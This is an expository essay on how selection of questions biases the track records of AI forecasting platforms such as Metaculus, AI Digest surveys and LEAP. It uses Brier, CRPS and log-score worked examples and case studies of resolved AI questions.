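# Selection effects in the track record of AI forecasting questions

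## How a forecasting question becomes part of a track record

A forecasting platform is a website that collects many people's expectations about future events and combines them into one forecast. Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly. Manifold and Polymarket are prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a share serves as the probability. All three host questions about artificial intelligence, such as whether a model will reach some score by some date, how much money an AI lab will earn, and when a machine will match people at a given kind of work.

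People usually trust these forecasts because of a track record, meaning a crowd's or a single forecaster's scores on resolved questions. Readers use the track record to judge accuracy over a larger set of questions, the target population, which also includes questions that are still open, questions that nobody could settle and questions that nobody wrote. If the scored questions differ from the others in difficulty or outcome, the track record misrepresents accuracy over the target population, even when every score is correct. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

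### From proposal to score

A hypothetical question such as "Will an AI system score at least 90% on a certain mathematics benchmark before 1 January 2028?" can enter a track record only if someone thinks of it. On Metaculus, staff write many of the questions, and any logged-in user can propose one. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit the ones they keep. They receive more good submissions than they use, because they try to approve only as many questions as forecasters can give proper attention to. The track record therefore omits both the questions nobody proposed and those the moderators passed over. Users can also create private questions, which skip the review and don't count toward anyone's public score.

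If the question survives, it has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding which outcome it resolves to and on what evidence. Its author also sets a closing date, after which nobody can forecast, and a resolution date. Once the question opens, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a while so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones. It then shows the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Until November 2024, the site also maintained the Metaculus prediction, an aggregate that weighted users by their past performance and pushed the result towards 0% or 100% because averages are usually not extreme enough.

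After the question closes, an administrator resolves it. The benchmark question should resolve as Yes or No. It can also be resolved as ambiguous, if nobody can establish what happened, or annulled, if the facts are clear but the question's wording or assumptions failed. Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions. The question can also remain unresolved because its resolution date is far off or no administrator has got to it.

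Some questions drop out before they become part of a track record. Of the 111 AI questions that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Some of the other 42 were not yet due, since the longest ran for more than six years.

The analyst can also drop the question. To measure how well the crowd forecasts AI, an analyst has to decide which questions count as AI questions, which aggregate forecast to score, and at what point in a question's lifetime to score it. In 2023 Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus selected every resolved question that had at least one of four AI category labels. This gave them 64 binary (yes-or-no) questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users, and 88 continuous (number or date) questions, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114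 users.

### Three scoring rules

The Brier score of a forecast on a binary question is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose the crowd gives the benchmark question 70%. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is Yes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is No. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, and someone who picks probabilities uniformly at random averages 0.33.

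The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Not every reasonable-looking rule has this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that rewards exaggeration, in which a forecaster's score is the probability they put on whatever happened. Asked whether a fair die will show a six, a person who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average under that rule, and a person who says 5% scores 0.80.

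On continuous questions users submit a whole probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats such a question as a bundle of binary ones, one for each threshold $x$ ("will the value be at most $x$?"), and averages their Brier scores:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{o \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value at or below $x$, $o$ is the actual value, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{o \le x\}$ is 1 if $o \le x$ and 0 otherwise. Metaculus rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1. A flat distribution over that range is the equivalent of forecasting 50% on a yes-or-no question. It scores 0.083 if the actual value is in the middle of the range and 0.33 if it is at either end. Flat distributions averaged 0.172 over the 88 questions in the Metaculus review.

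Because of the rescaling, the same forecast with the same miss gets half the CRPS if the question writer doubles the width of the range. A continuous score therefore depends partly on the chosen range, which is a reason for some caution about the review's finding that the crowd did better on continuous questions than on binary ones.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened (for continuous questions, of the probability density at the actual value). In Metaculus's version, higher is better, and a 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the answer is Yes and −1.20 if it is No. The log score is unusual in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the answer is Yes and subtracts 2.3 if it is No, and a forecast of 0% on something that happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids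 infinite scores by limiting binary forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

The choice of scoring rule can affect how two sets of forecasts compare. On the review's continuous questions, the community prediction was slightly ahead of the Metaculus prediction by CRPS, 0.096 to 0.103, but further ahead by log score. In the discussion under the review, Metaculus explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst questions, that making the forecasts more extreme had worsened this, and that the log score penalises overconfidence more than CRPS does.

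Since forecasts change while a question is open, Metaculus averages the score over time. If the crowd's forecast was 40% for the first half of the time the benchmark question was open and 70% for the second half, and the answer was Yes, the Brier score would be the average of 0.36 and 0.09, or 0.225.

### Why the choice of questions moves the average

Suppose an event has probability $p$, given what forecasters could know at the time, and the crowd says $q$. The expected Brier score is

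$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The second term is the crowd's error. It is zero only when $q = p$, which is why the Brier score is proper. The first term does not depend on the crowd's skill, and it is the only term left for a calibrated crowd, one whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time.

A calibrated crowd has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on a question at 50%, 0.21 on one at 30% or 70%, and 0.0475 on one at 5%. If it forecasts a hundred questions at 50%, its average score is 0.25. If a hundred questions at 5% are added, its expected average falls to 0.149, even though the crowd is no better at forecasting.

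*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the extreme case of a perfect hit rate on whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which is no achievement. The essay concludes that one can only compare forecasters with each other. When forecasters answer the same questions, the term $p(1-p)$ does cancel out of the expected difference in their scores. But a ranking only compares forecasters, so a reader can't use it to judge how far to trust one crowd's 30%.

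The effect of leaving questions out has an exact formula. For each question in the target population, let $L$ be the loss that the forecast earned or would have earned (a Brier score, say), and let $S$ be 1 if the question gets a score and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$E[L \mid S=1] - E[L] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,S)}{P(S=1)}$$

The left-hand side is the mean loss on scored questions minus the mean loss on all questions. The equation holds because the covariance is $E[LS] - E[L]\,P(S=1)$ and $E[LS]$ equals $P(S=1)\,E[L \mid S=1]$, so dividing the covariance by $P(S=1)$ gives the left-hand side.

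For example, suppose half the target population is easy questions with a loss of 0.05 and half is hard questions with a loss of 0.25, so the true mean loss is 0.15. Suppose also that 80% of the easy questions are scored but only 40% of the hard ones. The covariance between being scored and loss is −0.02, and 60% of all questions are scored, so the mean loss in the track record is 0.15 − 0.02/0.6 ≈ 0.117.

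A track record can miss most of the target population and still be right on average if being scored is unrelated to loss. Otherwise, the maximum bias depends on the share that is missing. Because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, the bias is at most $\sqrt{(1-P)/P}$ standard deviations of the loss, where $P$ is the scored share. For a set like Prieto's, with 69 of 111 questions resolved, the worst-case bias is 0.78 standard deviations, which is not small.

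### Filters that depend on the outcome

A filter's effect on a track record depends heavily on what the filter responds to. Some filters depend only on what people knew when they made the forecast, such as the question's topic, its popularity, or the forecast horizon (the time between a forecast and the resolution). An analyst who scores only questions about chip prices will get a different average from one who scores everything, because the typical $p(1-p)$ is different. That average describes a narrower population of questions, but within it, events that a calibrated crowd gives a 70% chance still happen 70% of the time. The score also stays proper, meaning that forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

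An analyst can even sort questions by the forecast itself. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, whose journal version followed in 2017, note that this does no damage, since a calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts are still calibrated when an analyst examines them alone. (A forecaster who could escape scoring by reporting a different number would be another matter.)

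Outcome-dependent selection, where a question's chance of getting a score depends on how it turns out, is worse. Suppose many questions each have a 30% chance of Yes. Every Yes gets a score, but only half of the Noes do. Among the scored questions the share of Yes is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or 46%. Compare an honest crowd that says 30% with one that says 46%:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score, all questions | Expected Brier score, scored questions |
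|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0.210 | 0.275 |
| 46% | 0.236 | 0.249 |

The honest crowd's forecasts are as good as anyone's could be, but on the scored questions it does worse than a person who says 50% every time. An analyst who saw only those questions couldn't detect the distortion, and would conclude that the crowd underestimates these events and advise it to raise its forecasts. If the filter dropped half of the Yeses instead of half of the Noes, the same crowd would score 0.161 and look better than it is.

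Lerch and colleagues describe the general case. If the true density of outcomes is $g(y)$ and a filter gives outcome $y$ the weight $w(y)$, the forecast with the best expected log score is a density proportional to $w(y)\,g(y)$ instead of $g(y)$. Other proper scores also stop being proper under such a filter. Forecasters then face the forecaster's dilemma, in which they can either misreport or report honestly and lose to people who misreport.

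Lerch and colleagues studied extreme events, which the public tends to remember as the only test of a forecaster. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official for failing to warn people, though the scientists were later acquitted. To show the effect of judging forecasters this way, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes that depended partly on a signal and partly on noise. The "perfect" forecaster knew the signal, the "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" knew the signal but deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast, when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.

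| Forecaster | Mean CRPS, all outcomes | Mean CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecaster does by far the worst over all outcomes but the best on the highest 5%. This reversal requires a good deal of noise. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough, the perfect forecaster came first even among the extreme outcomes. Questions about AI progress are presumably fairly noisy.

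Some scoring rules emphasize extreme outcomes and remain proper, so the perfect forecaster ranks first again. They score every outcome but give more weight to high thresholds. This works for a weather service, which eventually observes every day's weather. It doesn't help with a forecasting question that never resolved, because there is no outcome to score.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that merely sorting forecasts into groups by outcome biases the evaluation. For the honest crowd above, an analyst who reports Yes and No questions separately would find a Brier score of 0.49 on the Yes questions and 0.09 on the No questions. The analyst might conclude that the crowd fails to anticipate events, even though it gave every question exactly the right probability.

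### The dispute over Metaculus's AI questions

Metaculus wrote its 2023 review in reply to a critic. An analysis in March of that year had reported a community Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions and compared this with the 0.25 that a constant 50% would get, which made the crowd look close to chance. The review came to different figures:

| | Binary questions (Brier) | Continuous questions (CRPS) |
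|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus objected first that 0.237 came from "only a small subset" of its AI questions. The critic had used a single category label, "Artificial intelligence", while the review used four. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, broke the scores down by label in April, and the breakdown shows how much this matters:

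| Category label | Resolved questions | Community Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 46 | 0.234 |
| AI and Machine Learning | 45 | 0.210 |
| AI Milestones | 7 | 0.219 |
| AI ambiguity series | 7 | 0.203 |
| Any AI label | 64 | 0.210 |
| All questions on the site | 1,735 | 0.127 |

By this count, the disputed label covers most of the questions (46 of 64). Given the averages, the selection identity implies that the other 18 questions averaged about 0.15, which the critic left out. A label filters questions by what people knew beforehand, so the two figures are scores for different target populations, and neither is a mistake. The labels don't determine which population a reader interested in AI should care about.

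The second objection was that an average Brier score of 0.207 may come from hard questions rather than poor forecasting. A calibrated crowd expects a worse score than that on any question to which it assigns a probability between roughly 30% and 70%. Metaculus backed this with a simulation. It took the average community prediction on each of the 64 questions as the true probability, drew an outcome for each question independently, computed the Brier score, and repeated this many times. The simulated crowd was perfectly calibrated by construction, but still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

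The simulation shows that the data are compatible with calibration, but a calibrated crowd can still perform at chance. A crowd that says 50% on every question, when half of them resolve Yes, is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is exactly 0.25 and its forecasts give no information about which questions will resolve Yes. Metaculus was therefore wrong to conclude that the crowd can't be called near chance unless calibration can be rejected.

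The evidence against "near chance" is the gap between the crowd's score of 0.207 and the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get, but the sample is small. As a rough check, suppose the crowd had said either 30% or 70% on every question. The standard error of a 0.207 score over 64 independent questions would then be about 0.023, so the gap would be a little under two standard errors. AI questions are also not independent, since one strong model can settle several of them at once. The crowd probably did beat a constant 50%, but 64 questions are too few to be sure. The evidence from the continuous questions is stronger, because when Metaculus resampled them, the crowd's score fell back to the flat baseline less than 0.1% of the time.

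Grilo also tried a more demanding baseline than the constant 50%. For each question, he used the base rate from earlier questions in its categories as the forecast. This scored 0.248 on AI questions, so knowing how often such questions resolve Yes was of almost no use, and the crowd's advantage came from something else. His figure for the Metaculus prediction was 0.160, against 0.182 in the review. Neither analysis accounts for the difference. In Grilo's results, 0.182 is the Metaculus prediction's score one tenth of the way through a question's life, but the match could be a coincidence.

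Both sides could agree that the crowd scored worse on AI questions than on the site's questions in general, a point Prieto also made. Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder. That could explain the gap, because even a calibrated crowd would average a Brier score of about 0.127 if it gave every question a 15% probability, and a worse 0.210 if it gave every question 30%. But worse forecasting would produce the same gap, and the averages alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

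These 2023 figures cover questions that had resolved by the middle of that year, and Metaculus has since retired one of the two aggregates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides a newer record from a different kind of crowd. It compares the state of AI at the end of 2025 with the forecasts of 421 people, whom the AI Digest newsletter had recruited mostly from its own readers and followers. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

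The survey also had four binary questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own official risk rating for its models in four areas. Three resolved Yes. Their median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, for an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 baseline from forecasting 50% each time. The fourth, on persuasion, had a median forecast of 40%, but it never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. A Yes would have raised the average to 0.283, and a No would have lowered it to 0.233, better than the 0.25 baseline.

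## Which AI questions get written

A question can enter a track record only after someone has written it in a form that others can resolve. This filter can change the average score substantially, because questions that are easy to resolve may be easier or harder to predict than the rest.

### What moderators accept

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* say that a question should leave as little discretion as possible to the person resolving it, should preferably rely on "numerical data regularly published by a reliable publicly available source", and should name a fallback in case the source disappears. Metaculus rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it considers the question important enough to justify the work.

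The 15-minute limit strongly affects which AI questions get written. Looking up the top score on a benchmark's public leaderboard takes a minute. Finding out what share of new code at large banks comes from AI would require a survey, so unless a research group already runs one, the question can be accepted only as an exception.

Questions should also pass the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. Metaculus's examples of questions that do poorly on this test include "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" and whether the United States will decline as a world power. Metaculus suggests several testable substitutes for the second, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.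 It offers none for the question about AI goals, and they would be much harder to write because no organisation publishes comparable yearly data on AI goals.

Metaculus's rules generally exclude questions that could give someone a reason to do harm in order to win, though moderators can make exceptions for questions of wide public interest. A question on whether criminals will use a particular model in a major cyberattack presumably needs such an exception, unlike a question on the model's score in a hacking test.

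The rules mostly affect which AI questions appear, and they do not make AI questions scarce. AI is one of the six topics that Metaculus prioritises, and people who propose questions on those topics can tag the moderators to get their attention.

### Published numbers, funders and the news

The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, its call for the 2026 questions, shows how a question changes as it is made scoreable. "Will Congress do a good job?" is no use. It is better to ask whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December 2026, and best to ask whether the first update of the *New York Times* approval tracker after that date will show it above 40%. Each version is easier to settle than the one before, but the final question is about a newspaper's estimate of popularity, and Congress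 could do a good job and still be unpopular.

Sometimes organisers choose questions from existing data. *Metaculus Launches the Forecasting Our World In Data Project* announced a tournament in which Metaculus took thirty measures from the online data repository Our World in Data, including supercomputer performance, CO2 emissions and nuclear stockpiles, and asked for forecasts up to 100 years ahead. Because all thirty were already being tracked, they could not include a development that nobody was measuring yet.

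Funders also influence which questions get written. The FTX Future Fund supported the Our World in Data project. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2020 AI progress tournament and helped fund an expert survey that began in 2025. It also recommended a $532,400 grant for contests between language models and people, according to its *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments*. Funders usually set the topics and leave the wording to others, so they mainly influence how many questions each subject gets, if any.

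The news also influences which questions get written. Metaculus expects a question to interest other users, and recommends quoting predictions by public figures to show why it matters. This favours questions about claims that people are already arguing about. Such questions are probably harder than average, since people argue less about claims that everyone accepts.

### The AI progress tournament

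Open Philanthropy's tournament best shows the effects of these pressures because Prieto scored it by category. Open Philanthropy had recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind, another forecasting company, to collaborate with Metaculus on the tournament. The contract description already listed four themes: hardware and supercomputing, performance and benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact. Participants competed for $50,000 in prizes. The aim, according to *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*, was to use the forecasts to "build a map of the future of AI".

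The 111 questions fell into four categories that match the themes:

- Benchmark questions asked for the best score on a machine-learning test by a certain date.
- Compute questions asked about things like the performance of graphics chips per dollar, or the total power of the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers.
- Bibliometric questions asked how many papers in some subfield would appear on the preprint server arXiv.
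- Economic questions asked about such things as the market value of technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500 share index.

(The tournament's own page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), counts 90 questions, probably because it counts a group of related questions once.)

All four categories consist of numbers that are easy to look up, but it is less clear whether they measure AI progress. Prieto had doubts about two of them. Most TOP500 machines run numerical simulations, as far as he could tell, and some of the top performers have no graphics chips. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing.

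The Metaculus prediction at closing had an average log score of 0.701 on the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023, compared with 2.17 on all resolved continuous questions on the site. A flat distribution over a question's range scores zero, and about 70% of the forecasts did better.

Harder questions could explain the unfavorable comparison with 2.17, as they could the crowd's poor Brier scores on AI questions. Prieto also suggests that the questions attracted less effort, or lower-quality effort, despite the prizes. He found no correlation between a question's score and its number of forecasters. This is only weak evidence against low turnout as the cause, because every question had between about 25 and 100 forecasters, and adding more to a crowd of 25 may make little difference.

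The question writer's choice of range affects this score, as it does the CRPS, because the score compares the crowd's probability density at the actual value with that of a flat forecast over that range. If the score uses natural logarithms, doubling the range while nothing else changes halves the flat forecast's density and raises the crowd's score by ln 2, or about 0.69. Ranges about four times as wide, relative to the crowd's uncertainty, would then be enough to raise the score from 0.701 to 2.17.

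An earlier set of Metaculus AI questions shows how much the result can vary within one subject. In late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts answered questions on a separate part of the site. Their 11 resolved continuous questions averaged 1.766. Both the forecasters and the questions were different, so it's impossible to tell which difference mattered.

Prieto mainly wanted to know whether the crowd was biased, expecting too much progress or too little. For each question, he found the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which the actual value fell. For example, the actual value is at the 90th percentile if the crowd put a 90% probability on lower values. He reversed the scale for measures where a lower number means faster progress. If the crowd is unbiased, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100 and average about 50. A higher average means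 progress was faster than the crowd expected.

Pooling all the questions, he could not reject an even spread. But the categories look very different from one another:

| Category | Resolved questions | Average percentile of the actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 |
| Compute | 10 | 24 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 23 |
| All questions | 69 | 44 |

The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and papers. It also overestimated the economic indicators, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The pooled figure is near 50 mostly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

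The overall result therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the organisers commissioned. If 64% of the questions had been about benchmarks, instead of 46%, and the crowd's results within each category had stayed the same, the average would have been exactly 50. If each category had counted equally, the average would have been 37, more than three standard errors below 50 if the questions were independent, and the main conclusion would have been that Metaculus overestimates AI progress. An analyst who looked only at benchmark questions would have concluded that Metaculus underestimates it.

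The questions weren't independent, however. Several series supplied more than one question (the image benchmark COCO appeared with three different dates), so a single surprise could make the forecasts wrong for a whole group. Two of the ten compute questions concerned graphics-card performance per dollar, and when card prices jumped in 2021, both results fell below almost everything the crowd had thought possible. The exact averages are therefore unreliable, though the difference between benchmarks and the other categories is fairly reliable.

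The table does not firmly establish that AI advances quickly on tests while its effect on the world lags behind. Prieto is wary of this reading, partly because the measures are doubtful and partly because most of the questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or soon after. Forecasters in the 2025 survey were also far too low on the revenue of AI companies, which is another reason for caution.

### How the mix changes the score

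The mix also affects the Brier score of a calibrated crowd. Suppose the crowd faces two kinds of yes-or-no question. Trend-continuation questions ask whether something will go on as before, and have a 95% chance of Yes. Trend-break questions ask about a departure from the trend, and have a 50% chance. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.25, so if a fraction $s$ of the questions are about trends continuing, the expected average is

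$$0.0475\,s + 0.25\,(1-s) = 0.25 - 0.2025\,s$$

The crowd's average score is about 0.088 when 80% of the questions are trend-continuation questions and 0.169, nearly twice as bad, when 40% are, even though its skill is the same. Each shift of ten percentage points in the mix changes the average by about 0.02. In Metaculus's 2023 review, the gap between the crowd and a constant 50% forecast was 0.043, and a shift of about 21 points in the mix would have changed the crowd's average by the same amount.

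From this one might expect that a preference for regularly published numbers always flatters the crowd, since such numbers tend to follow trends. But it depends on where the writer puts the threshold. Suppose that the trend in some benchmark points to a score of $m$ at the end of next year, that the crowd's uncertainty around this is a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the question asks whether the score will exceed $t$. The probability of Yes is $\Phi\left((m-t)/\sigma\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $m$ at 70% and $\sigma$ at 10 percentage points:

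| Threshold in the question | Probability of Yes | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.022 |
| 53.6% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| 60% | 84% | 0.13 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 16% | 0.13 |

The benchmark, data and crowd are the same in every row, but the expected score varies by a factor of eleven. When a writer sets the threshold at the value extrapolated from the trend, the question is as hard as a coin toss, even though the series is very regular.

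Writers have good reason to avoid near-certain questions, because a question at 98% is dull and a contest needs questions on which people disagree. But questions about whether a trend will break can be easy if the break is very large. For example, if a calibrated crowd gives a 2% chance that every major AI company will stop training new models for a year, its expected Brier score is about 0.02. A track record with many questions about published series could therefore look too good or too bad, and an analyst has to check the actual probabilities, not just the question categories, to find out which.

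### Developments that nobody asked about

The tournament ran from December 2020 to May 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that release made most of the public notice AI. None of the tournament's four themes covered how many people would use an AI product, so someone could have forecast every benchmark perfectly without predicting anything about ChatGPT.

The selection identity from the previous section covers unwritten questions in principle, because it includes the loss a forecast would have received. But nobody can calculate that loss, because unwritten questions have no forecasts and there is no list of them to average over.

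A critic who lists the big surprises of the past few years and counts each one as a failure runs into the forecaster's dilemma again. Suppose nobody wrote questions about fifty conceivable developments, each with a 2% chance, and one of them happened. If a crowd had given 2% to all fifty, its Brier score would have been 0.96 on the one that happened and 0.02 on average over the fifty. The critic sees only the 0.96, because people don't remember developments that nobody thought of and that never happened.

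Missing questions can do harm even when the crowd is well calibrated, because people who consult a forecasting site for warning of new developments get no warning of those that have no question. Accuracy scores cannot measure that failure. The best one could do is ask informed people at the start of each year to list the developments they would want to know about, then check at the end of the year how many had questions and how many important events were missing from the list.

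### Recent question sets

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends that a question set include both questions that are "rigorously resolvable albeit of shaky relevance" and questions that are clearly relevant but hard to resolve. The AI question sets of 2025 and 2026 have handled this trade-off in different ways.

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 11 questions: five on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's risk ratings, one on revenue and one on public concern. Epoch AI explains that the survey tracks something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI systems automate AI research, capabilities then surge, and various dangers follow, so about half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. For dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, the survey used OpenAI's classification of its own models, so those questions were partly about what the company would be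 willing to report. Some forecasters assumed that OpenAI would be reluctant to announce higher risks, which Epoch AI thinks may have lowered their estimates a little.

Both the successes and the failures on this survey need careful interpretation. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact partly because of timing. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open, so more than half of the year's rise was already public when two thirds of the participants answered. On the poll question about the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, the median forecast was 2% and the result was 0.625%. The forecast was about three times the result, but the difference was less than 1.5 percentage points.

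The 2026 survey is similar. The AI Futures Project, which worked on it with AI Digest, writes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that it focused on the developments it thinks "are most important to track". The questions cover benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and uplift (the help that AI gives people with a task). Every question is optional, which adds another small selection effect, because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

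In the same announcement, the AI Futures Project extends a track record to a larger target population. The 2025 forecasters had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which it defines as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Since they were about right on benchmarks, it writes, this would "naively indicate" that AI is roughly on track for that date. But it also reports that forecasters with median dates of 2030 or earlier did about as well as those with later dates. If the scored questions could not separate the two groups, doing well on them is hardly evidence for either group's date. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect benchmarks to rise quickly and human-level AI to come late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. No question in the survey tested this belief directly.

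One of Metaculus' several AI collections, *Future of AI* (2024), runs until 2048 and builds on key questions chosen by Arb Research, a consultancy. People looked for important questions first, but they still had to make each one resolvable.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) measures how well AI systems forecast. Its topics include science, health and geopolitics as well as AI. Developers' bots compete in a $50,000 tournament every four months and a $1,000 one every two weeks. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, all the questions in the main tournament resolved within its four-month season. One asked where March 2026 would rank in the US weather agency NOAA's record of global temperatures, and another resolved to a dollar figure from the Energy Information Administration. This is a sensible way to compare bots with professional forecasters, who answer some of the same questions. But a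 good score is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI, because it may come largely from questions about temperatures and prices.

The most ambitious of these projects is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's first three waves included 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, 60 "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Panel members answer five or six questions about once a month. The organisers find topics in research papers, policy reports, prediction platforms and the public writings of leading AI figures, and take suggestions from advisers and the panel itself. They sort the questions into inputs, capabilities, adoption, impacts and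 broad scenarios.

LEAP has more money for resolving questions than a volunteer moderator, so it can ask a wider range of them. If Epoch AI stops publishing credible FrontierMath results, the institute will consult at least three outside experts, and in some cases it would pay for a new evaluation. Where no data exist, the panel will estimate the true value on the resolution date. LEAP can therefore ask what share of revenue from newly approved drugs will come from drugs that AI helped to discover, even though the answer would probably take more than 15 minutes to look up.

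Even so, the first three waves relied heavily on existing measurements. The forecast of private AI investment uses a series from the AI Index, the question on daily use of AI for companionship follows an opinion poll, and the question on the share of working hours in which people use generative AI draws on a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Murphy and colleagues give AI incidents as an example of the impacts they want to cover, but none of the 18 questions in those waves was about incidents. One question on adoption, about AI teaching tools in schools, was dropped from the analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. By the eighth wave the panel was also forecasting dates for artificial general intelligence, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The same wave included METR's task-length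 horizon, which measures the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate.

A broad question may change when it has to be scored. For its question about general AI progress, LEAP described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. No official statistic will show which scenario came true, so LEAP asked what percentage of its own panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match, instead of asking how likely each scenario was.

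Asking what share of a panel will call AI progress rapid is different from asking how likely the world is to most resemble the rapid scenario. A forecaster who is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that 30% of the panel will call progress rapid should answer 30%. So should a forecaster who is unsure how fast AI will progress, and who sees a 30% chance that the whole panel will call it rapid and a 70% chance that nobody will. Yet Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of a world that most resembles the rapid scenario.

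The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected to this reading in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and argued that respondents had probably misunderstood the question too, since it was long and complicated and did not remind them what they were estimating. The LEAP team corrected the wording of its report and defended the use of scoreable questions. It also maintained that its main findings were unaffected, which is plausible, since most of them rest on other questions. titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions that can be scored. The direct answers would never enter a track record, but they would tell readers what the experts thought about AI rather than about one another.

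## Why resolved questions have short horizons

LEAP's questions about 2030 can't be included in a track record until 2030. Every platform's record leaves out long-term questions until they resolve, and younger platforms' records leave out more of them.

### Young platforms and growing ones

A question's term is the time between its opening and its scheduled resolution date. On a platform that is $A$ years old, no question with a term longer than $A$ has reached its scheduled date. Some of these questions will have resolved early because the event had already happened, which causes a separate distortion. If users write questions at a steady rate, the share of $T$-year questions that have come due is $1 - T/A$. After ten years, that is 90% of the one-year questions, half of the five-year questions and none of the ten-year questions.

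Growth makes the imbalance worse, because recent questions then outnumber old ones, and only the short recent ones have come due. Imagine a platform that opened in January 2018 and adds a batch of questions every second January. Each batch contains equal numbers of one-year, three-year and ten-year questions, and is twice as large as the one before. Just before the 2026 batch, the record looks like this:

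| Batch | Questions written of each term | One-year questions due | Three-year questions due | Ten-year questions due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2020 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 2022 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 2024 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,500 | 700 | 0 |

One-year questions make up a third of the questions people wrote but 68% of those an analyst can score. The average term is 4.7 years for all written questions and 1.6 years for those that can be scored. If the four batches had been equal in size, 1,125 three-year questions would have come due instead of 700.

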